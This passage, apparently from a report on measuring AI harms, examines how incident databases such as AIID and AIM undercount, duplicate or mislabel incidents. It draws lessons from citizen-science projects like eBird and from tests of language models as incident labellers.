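Harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, far less than the AIID count, and the harm per conversation fell to 0.56 of its earlier level.

Most errors in the user figures cancel out of that last result, because the figures feed into both the number of harmful conversations and the number at risk, and one is divided by the other. The fall from 60 to 33 per cent comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grades of its own models. Those grades came from difficult conversations, so ordinary ones may have gone better and the true number of harmful conversations may be well below 4 million. The fall to 0.56 would still hold if the grades exaggerated the problem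 by the same proportion in both years.

It is riskier to assume that rival chatbots improved on the same schedule, because they accounted for about a third of use in 2025. If they had not improved at all, the harmful share would have fallen only to about 42 per cent, or 0.7 times its 2024 level. The trend could also be worse than average among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases.

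Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "Mitigating", meaning that use rose while harm per use fell. They tested this classification with a simulation that allowed their harm figures to be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and their exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to "Mitigating" and 9.8 per cent to "Escalating", in which harm per use also rises, and left 31.6 per cent unclassifiable. These weights are approximate because the researchers chose the error margins by judgement.

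*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison. It combined AIID incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents involving advanced AI, and combined user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending into a usage index. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about a fifth of their 2023 level. When the researchers left out any one data source, the result ranged from 11 to 31 per cent of the 2023 level.

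The fall in reported incidents per unit of use may reflect changes in reporting as much as changes in safety. Use rose 19-fold, but the number of journalists covering AI and of people submitting to AIID surely did not. If they could follow up only a limited number of cases, the probability that an incident was reported would fall as use grew, and reported incidents per unit of use would fall even if each use were as dangerous as before. Trout's company insures AI systems and has an interest in showing that they are insurable.

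Exposure to deliberate attacks is hard to measure. Criminals do not disclose how many scam calls they make, and most people never report a failed one. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks. They could classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud only by counting everyone who might have been targeted, a measure they call "a rather weak denominator".

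### Allowing for late reports and press attention

A database undercounts harms from recent months because some reports about them have not appeared yet. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, a method from disease surveillance. They measure how long past reports took to appear and use this to scale up recent counts. For example, if 60 per cent of reports usually appear within a month and 6 have appeared about last month's events, the estimated total is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10.

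Reporting delays vary widely. For self-driving cars, the team's fitted curve gives a median delay of about 17 days, but some very late reports raised the average to 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. The researchers therefore adjusted the data for the latest six months for cars and the latest four months for deepfakes.

This method can add only harms that someone will eventually report. Before fitting their curves, the researchers also discarded reports published more than five years after the event or dated before it, usually 8 to 13 per cent of records. Many of these are probably errors, but the rule would also remove a scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits case if it took more than five years to come out.

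California's collision reports made it possible to test whether delay explained AIID's gaps. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while AIID never recorded more than 4 incidents in any month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.12). Shifting AIID's figures by two months to allow for delay raised the correlation to only 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

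Late reporting therefore can't explain most of the mismatch. The press was covering different events. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero, but AIID's count rose because the press covered the suspension.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues also tried to correct for public attention, which they measured with Google searches for "deepfake". They measured how widely the tools had spread with stars on GitHub, which programmers use to bookmark software. After these adjustments, the estimated risk rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But people probably search for deepfakes more when there are more of them, so correcting for attention may also remove some of the harm from the estimate. GitHub stars also measure a tool's popularity among programmers rather than its use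 by criminals.

### Comparing two databases

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two databases allow a similar calculation. Suppose one holds 200 incidents, another holds 300, and 100 are in both. The first database caught 100 of the 300 in the second, or a third. If it also caught a third of all incidents, there must be 600:

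total = incidents in A × incidents in B ÷ incidents in both = 200 × 300 ÷ 100 = 600

The two databases together hold 400 different incidents, so both missed an estimated 200.

The calculation works only if an incident's presence in one database does not make it more likely to be in the other. Incident databases break this condition because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources. A Guardian story can put an incident in both. If shared sources raise the overlap from 100 to 150, the estimated total falls to 400, although the true number is unchanged. Failing to match two records of the same incident lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

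| | In both | Different incidents recorded | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases work independently | 100 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Shared news sources raise the overlap | 150 | 350 | 400 | 50 |
| Editors fail to match 20 shared incidents | 80 | 420 | 750 | 330 |

The databases also copy one another directly. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene listed AIAAIC among the seven biggest submitters to AIID, with 25 incidents. Rewards for submissions could increase the overlap and make both records look more complete, since volunteers could send every story to two databases for credit in each. AIM can also list one event several times, which inflates one of the totals used in the calculation.

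Differences in how well known the harms are cause a larger error, even when the databases work separately. Suppose each database has a 90 per cent chance of recording each of 100 famous harms and a 10 per cent chance of recording each of 900 obscure ones. Each database would hold about 180 incidents, and they would share about 90. The formula gives 180 × 180 ÷ 90, or 360, when the true number is 1,000. The estimate is too low because the famous harms usually appear in both databases, which makes the databases seem more complete than they are.

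Statisticians can allow for some of this by adding a third list, but one built from the same news would add little. It would be more useful to pair a news database with a list that receives cases by another route, such as calls to a poison control service. Jiao and colleagues' collection of incidents involving children would also have been more informative if they had published how many incidents appeared in more than one source before they removed the duplicates.

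An estimate of self-harm cases would be fragile because the counts are small. For 2025, AIID had six incidents about individual people and AIM had three. If all three were among AIID's six, the formula would give a total of 6, but if only one were, it would give 18. Either total would cover only cases that could reach the press, whereas the estimate from company figures was 4 million harmful conversations.

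### Counting repeat reports

Researchers can also find clues about missing reports within a single dataset. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg developed a method for New York's 311 service, which takes residents' complaints about problems such as fallen trees. The city does not know when a tree fell, so it cannot measure how long the first report took to arrive. But once someone reports the tree, the city knows it is there and can count how many other people report it.

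Many repeats imply that residents notice and report that kind of problem quickly, so few go unreported. If each problem brings an average of m further reports in 30 days, and people report independently at a steady rate, the chance that nobody reports a similar problem in 30 days is

e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718.

| Average repeats in 30 days | Problems never reported | Actual problems for every 100 reported |
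|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 105 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 254 |

Two neighbourhoods with 100 reported trees each could therefore have very different numbers of fallen trees. A city that sent crews only in response to reports would serve the neighbourhood with fewer repeat reports much worse.

The method assumes that people report at the same rate before and after the first report, and that they don't stay silent because they think someone else has already called. It also assumes that problems of the same kind in the same area are about equally noticeable. Each problem must last for the whole 30 days, or the calculation must use the shorter time before the city fixed it. The city must also recognise which reports concern the same tree.

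News stories violate the first of these assumptions. Once a newspaper covers an AI harm, others copy the story, so the first report causes most of the later ones. AIID had 565 reports on the 75 self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues examined, or about 6.5 repeats for each. Treating these reports like calls about a fallen tree would imply that AIID missed only about 1 incident in 700, but California's collision reports show that it missed far more.

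Rewards can distort the method too. A volunteer who climbs AIID's leaderboard by adding articles to known incidents raises the number of repeats without making any new harm more likely to be reported. The formula would then give a higher estimate of how complete the record is.

A chatbot company might use the method on complaints from its own users, who usually don't know what others have reported. If many people separately complained about the same dangerous answer to a common question, the company could use the repeats to estimate how many such faults went unreported. This would count faults, not people harmed. Many passersby can report the same fallen tree, but only one user saw the conversation that harmed them, so there may be nobody else to send a repeat.

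### Harms that leave no record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue the lender, no journalist investigates, and the lender replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern.

If the model unfairly refused 10,000 people and the reporting probability was zero, a database would have no entries about the refusals, just as if the model had refused nobody. Statisticians can estimate a small reporting probability from the cases that are reported, but here there are none. Adding 5,000 harms with zero reporting probability to the invented example of famous and obscure cases would leave the estimate at 360.

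Knowing the exposure would not help much either. Even if the lender published the number of loan applications, a researcher would still need to know what share it had wrongly refused. A survey could find people who had been refused, but most would not know that their postcode was the reason.

Experts could still offer a range based on similar lenders. Mengesha and colleagues advise against publishing an estimate when the top of a plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when experts can't agree on one. They treat "unclassifiable" as a finding because a government can use it to decide where to collect data.

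For the credit model, someone would have to compare the lender's decisions across postcodes for applicants with similar finances. An auditor with access to the files could do this, but a volunteer could not. The comparison would create the first record of the harm and directly count the people affected, so there would be no need to estimate a reporting probability.

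## Whether expert checking makes reports accurate

Volunteers misread stories, people seeking bounties sometimes invent them, and companies can describe their own failures vaguely, so every reporting scheme needs somebody to check the reports. eBird runs records through a software filter and sends the unusual ones to local experts. iNaturalist and Snapshot Serengeti, a project that identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras in Tanzania, have several people look at the same photograph. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) read the documents that submitters send.

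### eBird's filter and its reviewers

eBird's filter is a table of the highest count that local volunteers would expect for each species at each time of year. In the example that eBird gives from Lubbock County, Texas, the software flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, and any barn swallow at all in the depths of winter. Everything within the limits goes straight into the public database. When the software flags a record, the observer has to add details, and the record stays hidden until a volunteer reviewer accepts it. If the evidence is too thin, the reviewer marks it "unconfirmed" and only the observer can see it.

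Reviewers have little time for each record. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reported that more than 1,300 reviewers had spent over 190,000 hours checking almost 23 million records since 2002, or about 30 seconds per record. At the time, they were accepting 57 per cent of the records they evaluated. Thirty seconds is enough to check a record with a clear photograph, but not to investigate a doubtful claim.

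The 23 million were under 5 per cent of the half a billion records eBird then held. Experts rarely see a mistaken report of a common bird in its usual season. As a partial safeguard, any user who filed at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report a photograph with the wrong species name, but most records have no photograph.

### Birds that nobody saw

Streby and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, tested this system by sending it invented sightings. They wanted to know whether eBird treated people differently by region, sex or race, so they created 196 fictitious birdwatchers, four for each American state except Hawaii, with names that readers would associate with men or women and with Black or white people.

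Between January and May 2017, the researchers filed several ordinary lists for each fictitious birder, each made by copying about three-quarters of the species from a real birder's recent list at the same place. In April or May, they then filed a list for each birder that included one bird slightly outside its expected area or season. For example, one list reported a fox sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on 9 May, when the filter's season for the species ended after the first week of the month. When the software prompted for details, the researchers entered one of four short notes at random, such as "Saw Clearly" or "Saw Well".

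Researchers submitted 19,491 invented sightings to eBird, of which 19,296 fitted its expectations and 195 did not. They checked the outcomes in October 2017 and found no further changes in October 2018 or January 2020, when they deleted everything.

| | Submitted | Left in the analysis | Public in eBird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sightings | 19,296 | 19,295 | 19,295 (100%) |
| Unexpected sightings | 195 | 93 | 27 (29%) |

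The University of Toledo's ethics board barred the team from using the other 103 records. It objected to data gathered after the researchers had exchanged emails with eBird's reviewers, so the 102 missing unexpected sightings are probably the ones that a reviewer asked about. The ban also left too few records to test for bias by region, sex or race. Henry Streby, who works at that university, is the only named author. Three others stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

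### How invented birds became a rate for true ones

Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird accepts all false sightings that fit its expectations but only 0 to 29 per cent of true sightings that do not. They never submitted a true sighting, so they inferred the second range. The 29 per cent is the acceptance rate for plausible invented sightings (27 of 93). They applied it to true sightings of the same kind because, they reasoned, a reviewer who has only a species, a date, a place and a note saying "Saw Well" can't tell whether the observer really saw the bird. The 0 comes from their assumption that reviewers accept fewer records as a bird gets further from its expected range or season, until they accept none.

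The inference holds only for true sightings with equally poor evidence. eBird tells birders that "seen well" is not enough on its own, and asks for field notes, photographs or recordings. A birder who had really seen an odd sparrow could often supply one of these, and one who sent a good photograph would probably do much better than 29 per cent.

The 66 sightings that never became public may not have been rejected either. Streby and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether a reviewer had turned a record down or nobody had looked at it, and they report that 34 per cent of the unexpected sightings received no apparent scrutiny in the first months. That is 66 of the 195, so perhaps all the missing records were simply waiting. According to eBird, a record stays in the queue until someone acts on it, but the newest records appear at the top and old ones can wait a long time. Scientists who download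 the data miss a sighting stuck in the queue for two and a half years just as they miss a rejected one, but fixing the delay takes more reviewers rather than more open-minded ones.

The missing 102 make the acceptance rate very uncertain. It would have been 66 per cent (129 out of 195) if reviewers had eventually accepted all of them, and 14 per cent if they had accepted none.

The Cornell Lab does not appear to have published a reply to the audit by early December 2026. Its account of eBird's review process contradicts the audit on one point. Streby and colleagues say that rejected sightings usually disappear from the observer's account permanently, while the Lab says that reviewers cannot change anyone's records and only decide what the public sees.

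Alexander Lin-Moore responded in August 2026, in a comment on the preprint page of *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*. He pointed out that most of the fabricated records that triggered the filter never became public, which is the filter's purpose. He also objected that the researchers had deceived volunteer reviewers and drawn sweeping conclusions from four numbers. Streby replied that such misreadings were to be expected from "those deeply tied to eBird".

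Lin-Moore is right that keeping out 71 per cent of false records is a good result. But if reviewers would have kept out the same share of true ones, their decisions didn't help show which bird records were true and only made the database conform more closely to the filter. Reviewers can separate true records from false ones only if the evidence for them differs.

### What review removes

An invented example shows how much reviewers' accuracy depends on the evidence they have. Of 1,000 sightings, 940 are expected, and 2 per cent of those are wrong. The other 60 are unexpected, and half of them are wrong. Reviewers check only these 60. With only notes, they accept 29 per cent of the true sightings and 29 per cent of the false ones. With good photographs, they accept 90 per cent of the true sightings and 10 per cent of the false ones.

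| | False records in the public database | True unexpected sightings kept |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.9% | 30 of 30 |
| Review of bare notes | 2.9% | 9 of 30 |
| Review of good photographs | 2.2% | 27 of 30 |

Both kinds of review make the database more accurate, and the difference between them seems small (2.9 and 2.2 per cent), but the review of bare notes loses 21 of the 30 surprising sightings that were true. Overall accuracy barely reflects this loss because surprises are a small part of the record. Most of the remaining errors are among the 940 expected sightings, which nobody reviewed.

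The audit by Streby and colleagues can't establish their further claim that eBird's data are irreparably disconnected from ecological reality, because it measured what happens to false records, not how many of real birders' records are false. The invented records of expected birds were also copied from nearby lists, so they mostly described birds that were probably there.

Christensen and Hoff cite two studies in which eBird trends closely match government surveys. Such a match would be very unlikely if the filter alone determined what the data showed. It is less reassuring about birds that are moving into new areas, since the filter affects those sightings most. Suppose a species settles in a county and birders see it 30 times a year, but reviewers make only 10 of those sightings public. When the volunteers change the filter, 30 sightings a year become public and the species appears to have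 tripled. eBird updates its filters regularly, in some regions every week, which should shorten the delay. Lin-Moore suggests comparing eBird with other records of species that are known to have spread, which would be a better test than the audit offered.

### Harms that look implausible at first

Such a filter would be worse for a database of AI harms, because much of the database's purpose is to find new kinds of harm. An editor who judged submissions by what chatbots were already known to do would have had good reason to doubt that one had led a man to eat sodium bromide for three months. That case, Incident 1166, was easy to accept because doctors had measured the bromide in his blood and published the result in a journal. If the man had sent in the same story himself, with no blood test or saved conversation, it would have looked much like the invented accounts that AI tools now produce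 in bulk.

AIID's editors accept documented allegations, so the journalists who write the documents do much of the judging of plausibility. A reporter who finds a reader's account too strange to publish acts like eBird's filter, except that the account does not enter a review queue and the decision leaves no record.

Editors could use a report's unusualness to decide how much time to spend on it, rather than whether to accept it. Familiar reports would need only a quick look, and strange ones would go to someone with time to request the conversation, the medical record or the court file. Reports that stayed unresolved could appear in a separate public list marked "unconfirmed". eBird shows such records only to the observer, so outsiders can't notice when five people in different places report the same unlikely bird. Five unconfirmed reports of the same strange chatbot advice might be the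 earliest sign of a real problem, or of one hoax that spread.

If editors start accepting a kind of harm that they used to reject, the count will jump, as it did for the invented species. Readers can allow for this only if the database publishes the date of each rule change and applies the new rule to old submissions as well.

### Many eyes on one photograph

Snapshot Serengeti sends each picture to many volunteers and takes the most common answer. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues report in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data from wildlife images* (2016) that more than 28,000 volunteers classified 1.51 million pictures, with an average of 27 people looking at each. The volunteers' combined answer matched the experts' on 98 per cent of the 3,829 pictures that experts had also identified. Five volunteers per picture were enough to get about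 90 per cent right.

iNaturalist asks for less. A record becomes "research grade" when at least two people have named the species and more than two-thirds of them agree. In 2024 the platform asked experienced users to identify a random sample of records again, and estimated that about 95 per cent of the research-grade ones were correct.

Combining answers works when people make different mistakes. Suppose a picture shows one of two similar antelopes and each volunteer has an 80 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. If five people decide separately, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If the animal is a rare lookalike that only 40 per cent of people recognise, the majority of five is right just 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single person's answer. People on iNaturalist can see names that others have already suggested, so their answers are less independent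 than votes cast alone.

High overall accuracy can also hide a poor record for rare things. Swanson and colleagues found that volunteers made more errors on rare species, both missing animals that were there and reporting ones that were not. This is partly because a few mistakes about a common animal can outnumber the real sightings of a rare one, the same effect that makes surveys overestimate rare harms. A category such as deaths after chatbot conversations could likewise contain many mislabelled reports, even if 99 per cent of the labels in the whole database were correct.

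Swanson and colleagues also found that disagreement among volunteers was a good predictor of wrong answers, so an organiser can send only the disputed pictures to experts. The same approach would be useful for AI incidents. Two editors could label every report separately, and a third could look only at the ones they disagreed on.

Pictures are becoming weaker evidence. eBird warns that AI editing tools can invent details in a photograph, often without the contributor noticing. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is easier to forge than a picture of a bird, and having more volunteers check a forged screenshot does little to expose it, because they all see the same false text.

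### When the judgement is social

Unlike identifying a zebra, deciding whether a benefits system treated a family unfairly depends partly on judgement. The nearest test of volunteers on this kind of task comes from Phoenix, Arizona. In *Citizen Social Scientists’ Observations on Complex Tasks Match Trained Research Assistants’*, SturtzSreetharan, Ruth and colleagues (2021) asked 162 volunteers to walk through nine public places, including a park, a coffee shop and an underground car park. The volunteers noted fixed features that might make older people, women, large people or people who are not white feel unwelcome, such as signs in tiny print and parking spaces too narrow for a large person to get out of a car.

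Three social scientists who had published on discrimination did the same walk. The 130 features that at least two of the three noticed were treated as the correct answers. The researchers then calculated the share of those features found by each volunteer and by each of 33 research assistants with at least 40 hours of training.

After a 20-minute briefing, the volunteers did about as well as the assistants, but both groups gave very different answers from the three professionals. If the researchers had compared only the volunteers and the assistants, the similar scores would have looked like proof of quality. Volunteers who had experienced discrimination did not find more of the features than those who had not.

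The professionals were not a perfect standard either. All three had helped to design the study, and a volunteer who spotted a real barrier they had missed earned nothing for it. An older volunteer who could not read a sign might be a better judge of its legibility than the professionals were.

### Two experts and ten incidents

Editors at AIID have to make the same kind of judgement with less evidence. If the document they rely on is wrong, the entry will usually be wrong too, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how often that happens.

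MIT researchers ran a pilot test of how consistently people label the entries, using ten AIID incidents. They chose one from each of seven risk domains, such as discrimination and malicious use, and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with a background in AI research worked separately, using only the incident reports. They rated the severity of ten types of harm and classified each incident's cause, its level of risk under the EU AI Act, and its risk domain and subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each.

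For severity and legal risk, the team used a score that corrects for agreement by chance. In its simplest form the score is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each call 90 per cent of incidents minor, they would agree 82 per cent of the time even by guessing at random in those proportions. If they actually agree 88 per cent of the time, they beat chance by 6 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.33. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. MIT's version also weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against 4 counts nine times as heavily as 2 against 3.

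The two reviewers had the same instructions and documents, but their agreement was low, at 0.31 on severity (conventionally called "fair") and 0.56 on legal risk ("moderate"). A chart of "severe" AI incidents could therefore change a good deal if a different expert did the rating.

Georgetown's harm taxonomy added detailed questions and examples to make its annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators bring their own cultures and experiences. Because some disagreement remains, the taxonomy of goals, methods and failures stores the passage of text behind each label and the annotator's reasons. A later reader who disagrees can then see whether the annotator read the source differently or applied the rule differently.

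### Language models as reviewers

MIT's team then asked eight language models to label the same ten incidents and compared their answers with the labels the two reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched those labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other before discussion. On subdomain, the leading models fell short of that baseline by about one incident.

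The models did worst on legal risk, where four of the eight scored below zero, meaning that they agreed with the experts less often than chance would produce. The team had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. After the team added five clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five kinds of label. It was also the most consistent of the eight, averaging 94 per cent consistency across three runs on the same incident, compared with 69 per cent for the least consistent model.

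The result is promising for databases that cannot pay people to read thousands of reports, but the comparison favours the models. The team measured the reviewers' agreement with each other and the models' agreement with the reviewers' joint answer. If two reviewers working separately are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, they agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussion always reaches the right answer, a model that is also right 80 per cent of the time agrees with the joint answer 80 per cent of the time. The model appears to beat the reviewers by 12 points although it is as accurate as either of them.

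The MIT team also wrote the new instructions after studying mistakes on the same ten incidents it used to score them, so the instructions may not help with other incidents. The team recognises this and plans to hold back some expert-labelled incidents for testing the instructions.

Ten incidents is also a small sample. If a model gets 7 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The severity score uses 100 ratings, but these are ten ratings for each of ten incidents, so one confusing news story can affect ten of them. The team treats gaps of one or two incidents between models as noise.

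Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on the language model they use to search AIID. Three people labelled incidents about injuries from self-driving vehicles, four labelled incidents about chatbots and self-harm, and the researchers calculated agreement for every pair of raters. Agreement on whether an incident fully matched the question was slightly higher between the model and people than among people, averaging 0.69 against 0.56 for vehicles and 0.81 against 0.68 for chatbots.

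Agreement varied more on the individual parts of that decision. On whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of harm, people agreed with one another at 0.80 but with the model at only 0.51. On the chatbot cases, one person's answers matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspected that this person might have seen the model's answers. They call the exercise a sanity check because it used one model, one run and few raters.

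None of these scores measures whether the labels are true. Both of MIT's reviewers were told to ignore anything they knew from outside the reports, so if a newspaper named the wrong chatbot, two careful reviewers and eight models could all repeat the mistake with perfect agreement. To catch such a mistake, someone has to check the court file or the company's logs, or ask the person who was harmed.

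### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

A database's total can be badly wrong even when each entry fairly summarizes a real article, as AIM's entries on chatbots and self-harm in the United States illustrate.

Mengesha and colleagues could not download AIM's whole collection, so they filtered it by country, type of system and type of harm and downloaded the results in batches of up to 100. They then used a language model to pick out the matching entries.

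The researchers read the matches and found that many were reports of the same deaths or of the lawsuits that followed, while others were general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. After they removed both kinds, three cases involving four people were left for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

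Only 4 per cent of the 2025 matches were separate cases. The duplicates also inflated the trend. AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so news of a death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can produce new entries for months. An increase from one case to three is too small to show a trend by itself.

AIID's human editors kept out most of the duplicates but not the general articles. People who read the entries caught both problems. That was manageable for 85 entries, but AIM holds about 19,565.

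### Checking a sample in depth

Editors who can't investigate every report can read all of them quickly or investigate a random sample thoroughly. Suppose a database has 1,500 reports, 300 of which (20 per cent) contain a serious error, and the editors have 250 hours. A 10-minute read catches a quarter of the errors in the reports it covers. A two-hour check, which includes calling the people involved and searching for original documents, catches 90 per cent.

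| | Quick read of all 1,500 | Two-hour check of 125 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 75 | about 22 |
| Apparent error rate | 5% | 18% |
| Estimated errors in the database | 75 | 270, probably between 170 and 370 |

The quick read corrects more than three times as many reports as the random sample. But an editor who took the quick read's 5 per cent as the error rate would underestimate the true rate by a factor of four. The random sample gives an estimate close to the true rate and also shows which kinds of error are common. If most errors were wrong dates, the editors could add a date check to the quick read.

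The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many reports it contains, and very little on the size of the database. A check of 125 reports out of 15,000 would give almost the same margin of error, which makes sampling especially attractive for AIM. The sample must be random, though. If editors check only the reports that look suspicious, they will find more errors per hour but learn nothing about the ones that look fine, which eBird's reviewers seldom check.

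Duplicates need a slightly different method, because a checker can't recognize one from the entry alone. For each entry in the sample, a checker would search the whole database for other entries about the same event. An entry with no duplicates counts as 1, and an entry that is one of four about the same event counts as a quarter. The average of these values, multiplied by the size of the database, estimates the number of separate events. If half of AIM's entries had no duplicates and the other half belonged to events with four entries each, the average would be 0.625, and the 19,565 entries would describe about 12,200 events.

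A random sample may include too few reports of rare and serious harms. Among 125 reports, for example, only one or two might involve a death. Editors could instead check every report of a death and a random share of the rest. When they calculated the overall error rate, they would give each ordinary report in the sample more weight to account for the ones they didn't check.

Rejected reports need sampling too. Suppose editors reject 200 submissions in a year, then recheck a random 50 and find that 5 described real incidents. They have probably wrongly rejected about 20 reports of real incidents that year, with a plausible range of 7 to 44. Nobody can make this calculation for eBird's unconfirmed records from the public data.

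Editors could also be tested with invented reports, as Streby and colleagues tested eBird, but with the editors' consent. A colleague outside the editing team would write some false reports and disguise some true ones that experts had already investigated, with the same quality of evidence in both. The editors would know that tests were coming but not which reports were tests, and the colleague would remove the false ones before they became public. Because some of the test reports would be known to be true, the editors could measure how often they reject true reports, which Streby and colleagues had to guess in the eBird audit.
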